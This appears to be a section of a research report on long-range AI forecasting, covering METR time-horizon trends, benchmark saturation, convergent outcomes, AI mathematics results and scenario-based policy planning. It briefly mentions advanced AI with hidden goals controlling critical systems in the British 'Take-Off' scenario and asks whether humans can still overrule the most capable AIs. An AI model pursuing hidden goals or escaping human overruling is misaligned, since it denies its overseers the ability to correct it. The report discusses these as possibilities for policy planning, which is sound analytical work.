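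Some of these problems affect the estimated growth rate of the time horizon less than its estimated length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only about four months.

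However, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the trend's early doublings took relatively little progress, which is a reason not to treat the whole record as one steady process.

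The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are used. METR's are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about real work inside their companies. Extending the benchmark trend to September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own employees' tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

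Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. If one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no AI can reach 80 percent success at any task length. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, and also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Still, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Someone forecasting AI's effect on office work should extend a trend measured on office work, even if its record is much shorter.

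### A benchmark with no room left

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, show how a trend can end while the technology keeps improving. The best score rose from about 75 percent in August 2025 to 81 percent at the end of that year, or roughly one and a half points a month. At that rate, it would pass 100 percent, the highest possible score, around the end of 2026.

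The benchmark stopped being useful before that. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Both faults distort scores near the top of the scale. If the tests for 10 percent of the problems reject correct answers, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 90 percent, and a model that has memorized the expected answers can score higher.

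Passing the benchmark was also a poor guide to the quality of the work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed, because the code was poor or broke a project's conventions. A forecaster who extended the score to 95 percent could have predicted it correctly and still been badly wrong about how much work maintainers would hand over.

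Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. The record of such a benchmark is too short to support a forecast for 2035. Combining many benchmarks into an index avoids this problem but makes the result harder to interpret.

Forecasters often deal with a ceiling by fitting an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, found that S-curves were the most widely used growth curves in the studies it covered. They suit a test with a known maximum of 100 percent but work much less well for AI's abilities, whose maximum nobody knows. METR decided against an S-curve for time horizons because it had seen no slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential.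 Small differences in the data would then produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Surprises in both directions

Recent trend-based forecasts have been too high as well as too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's result for GPT-5 that month, posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Another commenter called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80 percent success strong evidence against the ever-shorter doubling times in *AI 2027*.

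Half a year later, the surprises were in the other direction. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with a range of 5 to 66. By March her forecast looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The time horizon of a working week reported in November is at the top of her range, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

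The forecasting error was even larger for problems that a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast that the time horizon for such problems would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

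Growth in other measures of AI has slowed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy hardware after ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Extending the 2023 rate for three years would have given a figure about 14 times too high. AI has also improved less at work that calls for judgment. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the best models' designs had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

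A surprising result may reflect one unusually good or bad year or a lasting change in the rate, and the two have very different consequences. At the latest pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, going from Cotra's median of 24 hours to a 40-hour week would take less than three months. If that pace lasts, the time horizon at the end of 2030 will be about 90 times as long as it would be on the older trend of a doubling every seven months.

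## Which claims hold across many possible paths?

A forecaster can predict a convergent outcome, one that many different paths lead to, without extrapolating a trend or knowing which path events will take. Path-dependent outcomes instead depend on particular earlier events or choices.

Erdil drew this distinction in his interview with Patel. He thinks events from centuries ago can determine which languages people speak, which religions they follow and, to some extent, how they dress. But what cities look like, how people spend their days and what they buy depend mostly on current technology and economic conditions. If another country had colonized Brazil, people in São Paulo would speak a different language, but the city would probably still have office towers and traffic jams.

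Erdil extends this to moral values. He expects people's values a thousand years from now to depend mostly on which ones suit the economy of that time, and much less on what anyone does today.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Patel's counterexample was the abolition of slavery. British campaigners in the 1700s convinced their country that slavery was wrong, and the empire then used its power to end it. Patel saw no reason in principle why much of the world couldn't still have slaves.

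Erdil attributed the end of slavery to the Industrial Revolution rather than to the campaigners. In his view, industrialization made forced labor inefficient, and the deadly plantation work that few people would do for pay became a smaller part of the economy. It also made societies rich enough to act on a preference for equality that people had always had. Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s, although Britain could not have forced it to. Erdil doubted that slavery would have lasted a thousand years longer even if the Mongols had conquered more of the world and imposed it everywhere.

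Patel replied with the example of Rome. A historian he had interviewed estimated that roughly 20 percent of the people under Roman control were slaves, and that many of them did work other than farming. The historian argued that Rome had so many slaves because its economy was mature, and that slavery collapsed in Europe when the economy became simpler after the empire fell. If so, economic development has sometimes encouraged slavery. Erdil answered that many people in feudal Europe weren't free either.

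Historians of British abolition disagree about the same issue. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Industrialization didn't rule out forced labor either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each forced millions of people to work.

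Erdil's case would be strongest if many countries had abolished slavery for independent reasons. Russia's abolition of serfdom is a good example, but its reformers knew what western Europeans thought of serfdom, and Russia had just lost a war to Britain and France. Economic change probably made abolition easier, but this evidence doesn't show that it made abolition certain, and it is even less useful for predicting dates. A forecaster in 1780 who understood all the forces Erdil describes still couldn't have known that Britain would free the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s, or that Brazil would wait until 1888. Forces that work over centuries may not help much with a forecast for 2035, even if they are real.

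### How much of technology's course is fixed?

The case for convergence is stronger for inventions than for values. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now. It notes that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

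Isolated societies also converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. This is better evidence of convergence than the aluminum example, because Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry. But convergence depends on local conditions. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. A list of things invented twice also leaves out anything people could have invented but didn't.

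Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have held back some technologies. They argue that this works only when there are good substitutes, as coal and gas are for nuclear power, and that it failed for nuclear weapons, which have none. Human cloning is hard to fit into this argument because it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They say this is because cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

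Nuclear weapons are only a partial example of an outcome that holds across many possible paths. Once physicists understood fission, it may have been close to inevitable that somebody would build them, but which countries would have them depended on treaties, alliances and individual leaders. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries would have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Germany and Japan could have built one long ago but haven't.

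In *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago rejects the whole argument as fatalism and gives renewable energy as an example of a technology that people deliberately steered. *Human agency at stake* discusses another objection, that history can be deterministic and still turn on contingent events. Forecasters therefore can't assume that an outcome with definite causes would occur on many possible paths.

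Barnett and colleagues also accept that people can delay a technology. This matters little to their argument, which is about where technology ends up, but a ten-year delay can make a forecast for 2035 false even if they are right about everything else.

### Five tests

A forecaster can check a claim about 2035 or 2045 by asking five questions:

| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
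| Routes | Do several independent routes lead to it? | Erdil's distinction |
| Timing | Would the answer stay the same if AGI came ten years earlier or later? | Original synthesis |
| Concentration | Could a few people's decisions change the answer? | Besiroglu |
| Measure | Has someone stated how to decide whether it came true? | Forecasting platforms and tournaments |
| Record | Have similar claims been right that far ahead? | Studies of old forecasts |

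If shifting AGI's arrival by ten years changes the answer, the claim is largely a forecast of when AGI will arrive and can't be more reliable than such a forecast. The concentration test follows from Besiroglu's point that people could have much more influence if a few laboratories shaped the transition to advanced AI.

The next table applies the tests to nine claims. The verdicts are judgments, and both they and the combination of tests are original to this report. "Firm" means true in nearly every plausible future, and "likely" means more probable than not, with real doubt. "Conditional" means a forecast is useful only if it states what it depends on, and "open" means the evidence doesn't favor any answer.

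| Claim | Several routes? | Survives a ten-year shift? | Safe from a few people's choices? | Measurable? | Good record? | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's best AI on a fixed task costs less than a tenth as much | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Firm | Firm |
| AI does most software work | Yes | Probably | Mostly | With care | Mixed | Likely | Firm |
| AI can do every job that people do remotely | Yes | No | Partly | With difficulty | Poor | Open | Likely |
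| A particular company has the best AI | No | No | No | Yes | Poor | Open | Open |
| The best AI comes from the US or China | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mixed | Firm | Likely |
| The US is ahead of China | Partly | No | No | With care | Poor | Open | Open |
| US unemployment is above 10 percent | Yes | No | No | Yes | Poor | Conditional | Conditional |
| The most capable AIs have one particular goal | No | No | No | No | None | Open | Open |
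| Humans can still overrule the most capable AIs | Partly | No | No | Not yet | None | Conditional | Conditional |

Costs pass because better chips, better software and competition all reduce them, so all three would have to disappoint.

The software claim doesn't depend on AGI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people to consider three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the middle one, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days, though it is still far from surpassing people at most things. The main doubt about 2035 is that software work also includes deciding what to build, and companies may keep people for that.

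Full automation of remote work shows why one test isn't enough. Barnett and colleagues call it inevitable, because a person with better tools still has limited time, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as it can afford. Even if they are right, the claim fails the timing test. Erdil, one of those colleagues, gave full automation only about a 30 percent chance by 2035.

Of the two claims about countries, the broader one, that either the United States or China will lead in 2035, is fairly safe. Few other countries could assemble the chips, money and researchers to overtake both within nine years. It is much harder to forecast which of the two will lead. Patel suggested that China's factories and practical know-how would be a big advantage if growth came from making things. Besiroglu answered that the US has the larger economy and that its allies make important components that China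 can't get. Erdil expected differences in regulation to matter most. Any of these advantages could grow or disappear by 2035, and one election or export rule could change the balance.

Patel found a weak point in Erdil's account of slavery that bears on the goals of advanced AI. If people acted on their existing preference for equality once they became rich, powerful AIs might likewise act on whatever preferences their developers gave them. Erdil agreed that giving AIs bad values today could plausibly affect the future in some ways, but he doubted that anyone has much influence over most of what matters. Training choices at a few companies look like the kind of early event that makes an outcome path-dependent.

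Human control fails most of the tests, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. People who accept that automation is inevitable still disagree about what it would mean for everyone else. *Water Above the Ocean* also takes a technological determinist view, but warns that citizens won't necessarily live well if governments no longer need their labor. Their welfare would depend on kind rulers, or on a public with much less economic power than it has now.

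### What forecasters expected from mathematics

AI's mathematical results in 2026 show which parts of a surprise somebody could have predicted. In May, an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old geometry problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* described the proof as the first by an AI likely to merit publication in the field's top journal. In September, OpenAI announced that another model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. On November 20, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic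 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

People had argued long before this that AI would eventually do research mathematics. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson saw no reason why a computer couldn't simulate a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary, and wrote about what would be true "once the robots do overtake us". Simulating a brain is one route, and building a system that searches for proofs without resembling a brain is another. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in interviews with Epoch AI that researchers would use AI to scan a million possible statements and see which are true. OpenAI's batch of 4,000 problems was a step in that direction.

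Most forecasters were much worse at the timing. Many of the questions they answered were about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts' median for 2030 was about 20 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

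A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. In January 2025 the median answer was December 2033. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, it had slipped two years, to December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

These numbers were better than they look, because of the rules for settling the questions. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's article, noticed that the Clay Institute accepts a solution to a Millennium problem only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. He therefore gave AI a 2 percent chance by 2027, 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, but Mayland's 2 percent will still count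 as an excellent forecast, because a solution published in 2026 can't qualify before 2028. The only earlier solution was awarded the prize seven years after publication, and a similar delay would resolve even the 2030 question as "no". A stated measure makes it possible to grade a claim, but it may not measure what the reader cares about.

The best forecast came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had an interest in the outcome. Early in 2025, he said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and the press later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. A different company solved Navier–Stokes, close to the date he had suggested.

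Even in 2026, informed people disagreed about whether AI would soon match mathematicians. At that year's international congress, Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at mathematicians' work (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, published shortly before the autumn's results, called the models "nowhere near as capable" as experienced mathematicians. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) was describing AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

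### Why nobody expected 9/4

One of these results was the value of the matrix multiplication exponent. Multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns in the obvious way takes about n³ steps, and the exponent is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, and a page on *Matrix Multiplication* in a list of open problems still gave 2 as the conjecture in August 2026. In November, OpenAI published a proof that it is 9/4.

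Extending a trend wouldn't have produced this number either. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) quotes a specialist who called the improvements since 1987 "small" and extremely difficult to obtain. The best proven exponent fell from about 2.3755 to 2.3712 in those four decades. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken roughly another 1,100 years.

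The number comes from the details of a construction that nobody had found. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version in which c multiplications of polynomials do the work of c + 2, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

This is 2.367 when c = 10, which beats the old record, and 2.261 when c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that this kind of argument can't give a value below 9/4, and OpenAI's November proof shows that no other method can either. Someone who could have explained in 2025 why the answer was 9/4 would already have had much of the proof.

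Expert opinion is not a good substitute for proof. *Polls And Predictions And P=NP* (Dick and Ken, 2011) notes how often people guess wrong about whether mathematical statements are true. Forecasters can also guess wrong about AI in 2045. Even if they are right that AI will design most new drugs by then, they may have no way of knowing which diseases those drugs will cure.

### Claims that stay useful at long range

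A forecaster who can't predict the details can still choose a form of claim that doesn't need them.

**Bounds** state a limit instead of a value. Every upper limit that mathematicians had proved for the exponent, from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.371177 in 2026, was still true after the answer turned out to be 9/4, while the guess of 2 was wrong. Forecasters can't prove their limits, but they can leave a margin. For example, "By the end of 2035, matching today's best AI on a fixed task will cost less than a tenth as much" is true whether the cost falls 20-fold or 2,000-fold. A bound can be too loose to be useful, like the one everyone already knew, that the exponent was between 2 and 3.

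**Orderings** state which of two events comes first, such as "AI will do most freelance programming before robots do most home plumbing repairs." Suppose a forecaster expects the plumbing milestone five years after the programming one, and each date has a typical error of eight years. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the order has only a 67 percent chance of being right. If the same things speed up or delay both milestones, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance rises to 92 percent, even though neither date is easier to predict. Orderings are less reliable when the two events need different abilities. Cotra, for example, wrongly predicted that AI would book flights before it could do hour-long coding tasks.

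**Conditional forecasts** state what will happen if something else happens first. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the American economy, first in general and then under each of three scenarios. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the economists expect annual economic growth of 3.5 percent, with 55 percent of adults working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now. All the experts surveyed, taken together, attributed about half of that decline, around 10 million jobs, to AI. Labor force participation is a better measure than unemployment here because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

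Experts still disagreed when the condition was stated. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, not how fast AI would improve. The experts were also much more uncertain about the economy under the fastest scenario. A government could therefore learn more from studying how firms respond to automation than from another estimate of when AGI will arrive. The drawback of a conditional forecast is that nobody can score it if the condition never comes true.

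Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing conditions that a decision-maker controls. An official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance. "If the United States stops exporting advanced chips to China, Chinese models will be at least a year behind in 2035" is harder to estimate, but it concerns a choice the official has to make.

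**"At least one of these" claims** cover several possibilities without choosing between them. A forecaster in 2025 who expected AI to solve at least one Millennium problem within two years didn't have to know which. A policy example is "By the end of 2035, the United States, China or the European Union will require a license to train the largest AI models." If each has a 30 percent chance of doing so and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If all three always make the same decision, the chance is 30 percent.

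## What use is a scenario that will probably not happen?

Military planners prepare for wars they think will probably never happen. They can plan for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether an invasion is plausible, how bad it would be and whether anyone is ready for it. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the same way, as a source of scenarios to prepare for instead of dates to plan around.

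A preparation that costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in one particular future is worth buying if that future has more than a 2 percent chance of happening. A planner who puts the chance between 5 and 40 percent can therefore decide to buy it without a better forecast.

The same argument can justify almost any expense, because somebody can always describe a bigger disaster. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the downsides of preparing too early are easy to overlook. Rules that a large company can afford to follow may shut out a startup, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

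Sarma and colleagues separate policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Hiring people who understand AI, testing new systems independently and tracking trends are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. For policies that depend on timing, they want governments to state their assumption openly and choose triggers, meaning observable events that would make them reconsider. Suggested triggers include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The software trigger may be close, since by November leading models could already complete tasks of about a working week.

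Different policies also require different kinds of evidence. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory. Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, but a government has to start preparing it much earlier because the legislation and administrative work take years.

Sarma and colleagues want triggers to start a review rather than an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People tend to dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. A review lets officials use their judgment, but they may also decide to do nothing.

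This approach resembles Erdil's preference for flexibility but adds a list of things to watch for. It works badly if AGI is very close. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposed preparations wouldn't be ready by then.

### Five futures for British officials

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies a similar idea for the British civil service. When the office first did this in 2023, it chose five important uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote all the scenarios and made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because companies can use AI widely without replacing many people.

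| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic growth from AI, few job losses |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Models that anyone can download nearly catch up, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom with many new jobs |
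| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Mass job losses, with profits going largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI with hidden goals controlling critical systems |

The office doesn't estimate how likely any of these futures is. It also assumes that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. Suppose the Treasury wants to pay for retraining with a tax on the profits of British AI companies. The tax might raise enough in Augmented Growth, where fewer people need retraining. In Transformation Economy, far more people need help and most of the profits are abroad, where the tax can't reach them. Officials can find this weakness without agreeing on which future is more likely.

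But a set of scenarios can go out of date quickly. The lowest score on the office's scale for AI capability describes systems that support scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by themselves. The office published that scale in June, and in September an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. AI could still progress slowly in other fields, but its ability in mathematics in 2026 already seems to exceed what the two slowest scenarios describe for 2030.

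### Choosing a policy without probabilities

A planner with several scenarios and no probabilities still has to choose a policy. In robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer model to test it under thousands of combinations of assumptions, looking for futures in which it fails. They work out what the failures have in common, change the policy to cope with those conditions, and test it again. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Water managers have used the method to plan for shortages on the Colorado River.

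One way to compare policies is by regret. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss from the best policy for that future. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make companies submit powerful AI for outside testing. AI surpasses top experts before 2028 in the fast future, by 2035 in the medium one, and later in the slow one. The government can act now, wait, or prepare the law and hire the staff but start testing only when a trigger occurs. The table gives the loss from each policy in each future, with the regret in brackets.

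| Policy | Fast | Medium | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 (0) | 20 (5) | 20 (20) | 20 |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 40 (25) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Prepare and act on a trigger | 35 (15) | 15 (0) | 5 (5) | 15 |

Preparing wins, because its largest regret is only 15. It does so without any probabilities, but the result depends on which futures the government listed. Suppose somebody adds a "sudden" future, in which AI advances so quickly that the trigger comes too late. The losses there are 30 for acting now, 100 for waiting and 90 for preparing. The largest regrets are then:

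| Futures on the list | Act now | Wait | Prepare | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, medium and slow | 20 | 80 | 15 | Prepare |
| Medium and slow | 20 | 25 | 5 | Prepare |
| Fast and medium | 5 | 80 | 15 | Act now |
| Sudden, fast, medium and slow | 20 | 80 | 60 | Act now |

Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore decide the recommendation. Removing the slow scenario, for example because AI has already advanced beyond it, is enough to change the result. The Government Office for Science and CFG each chose five AI scenarios, but in one of CFG's a major incident leads to international diplomacy, and the British set has no close equivalent. Two governments comparing the same policies by the same rule could reach different answers because they started with different scenarios.

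The choice also depends on which policies are considered. Suppose the government also considers banning advanced AI, with losses of 0, 60 and 90 in the three original futures. Nobody would choose the ban, because its largest regret is 90. But it would be the best policy in the fast future, so considering it raises the regret of preparing there from 15 to 35. Acting now then becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 20.

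The example also assumes that officials will respond to the trigger. If they ignore it, the loss in the fast future is 100 instead of 35. Even an 8 percent chance of this raises the average loss there to slightly more than 40 and the regret to more than 20, so acting now is better. Governments have let many AI milestones pass without responding, so this is a serious weakness of any policy that relies on a trigger.

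Rough probabilities can help even without a full forecast. If the medium and slow futures are equally likely, the fast future must have more than a 40 percent chance for acting now to have a lower average loss than preparing. Most people don't need a precise estimate to know which side of 40 percent they are on. But Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts before 2028, might disagree among themselves about what to do.

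### Why the worst case isn't always the best guide

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) compares reasoning about how likely events are with reasoning about what is possible and how much it would matter. Thinking about possibilities corrects the common error of treating a small chance as zero. Before September 11, 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but didn't act because they considered the plot highly unlikely. Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from misjudging them, however.

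Many other biases remain. People anchor on one scenario even when they have several, and frightening scenarios make them confuse what could happen with what probably will. People also mistake a more detailed scenario for a more likely one, as most people did with Linda the bank teller. Officials who read the Government Office for Science's five scenarios will probably favor one, as Millett's executives did.

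Preparing for an unlikely scenario can also make a different disaster more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite research showing that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Fear of a surprise attack encouraged governments to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which increased the danger of an accidental war. Similarly, a government that prepared for an AI arms race by rushing money to its leading company could help start that race. The table of regrets leaves this effect out because in it, policy changes only the losses in each future, not which future happens.

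This weakens a claim by Sarma and colleagues that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones, though sometimes it does. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden wave of patients. More hospital capacity would help in almost any epidemic, whereas missiles on alert help only against the attack that planners had in mind. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a one-day exercise with the Canadian government in 2025, urges governments to assess and address the most challenging scenarios immediately. Before acting on that advice, governments should check whether their preparations would also help in other scenarios.

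Montgomery and Nelson recommend using a varied set of scenarios that includes ordinary ones. They also recommend staying close to existing technology, and warn against scenarios that depend on machine learning methods that don't exist yet. The advice about technology has worked badly for AI. A planner who followed it in 2020 would have ruled out reasoning models, which arrived four years later.

### A scenario that recommends

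In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario describes what its authors at AI Futures Project think governments should do. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the delay in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also trace existing chips, 98.5 percent of which the authors think can be found, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies keep building better AI, but only up to a limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human minds and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment under close guard. In 2040, once people are confident that AI is aligned, they give it control over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence soon follows.

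The authors decided against a longer delay because the agreement might collapse. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of chips might also be able to build a dangerous AI after a little more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller groups could eventually do the same.

The story is deliberately unrealistic in one respect, which is that the American government makes only good choices. Every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when that helps it. Alexander calls the plan a wish list. He recalls Kokotajlo describing it as a "floor", meaning that anyone who proposes another AI policy should be able to explain where it leads and why that is at least as good.

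The authors don't expect their plan to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance, and estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. If the 3 to 15 percent refers to governments adopting the plan, the chance that they adopt it and the agreement survives ten years without being badly weakened is about 2 to 8 percent.

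A plan with such low odds would make a poor forecast, but it can still be worth recommending. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it is good to recommend "what would actually be good" even to people who probably won't listen. It matters more whether a partial version would help. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, counts among the people behind the plan, thinks inspections and very open research would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest badly.

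The authors have found it hardest to answer criticism about what exactly they recommend. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, called the plan an optimistic forecast in a response titled *Selective Optimism*. He objected that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, the story has a handover in 2040. Ngo would prefer a slower one, and Mowshowitz reports that the authors would too, but someone who reads the story as a recommendation will reasonably conclude that they want it to happen then. Ngo suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz replied that a story like this needs them, and that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out.

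Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, made a harsher version of the same complaint. He argued that such stories mix description, prediction and recommendation, that their detail makes them seem more coherent than they are, and that it isn't very hard to write one that favors a chosen outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that the scenario should have separated description from recommendation better. It points to a supplement that lists the assumptions, but considers some mixing unavoidable in a story. It rejects the claim that favoring an outcome is easy, because the writers' own good ideas often turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan. It also compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which the invasion needed even though nobody expected events to follow them exactly.

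Checking that a story is consistent rules out some possibilities, but many consistent stories remain, including ones in which the agreement fails. The authors chose to tell one in which it succeeds. Readers can learn more about the plan's prospects from the authors' 48 percent estimate than from the story.

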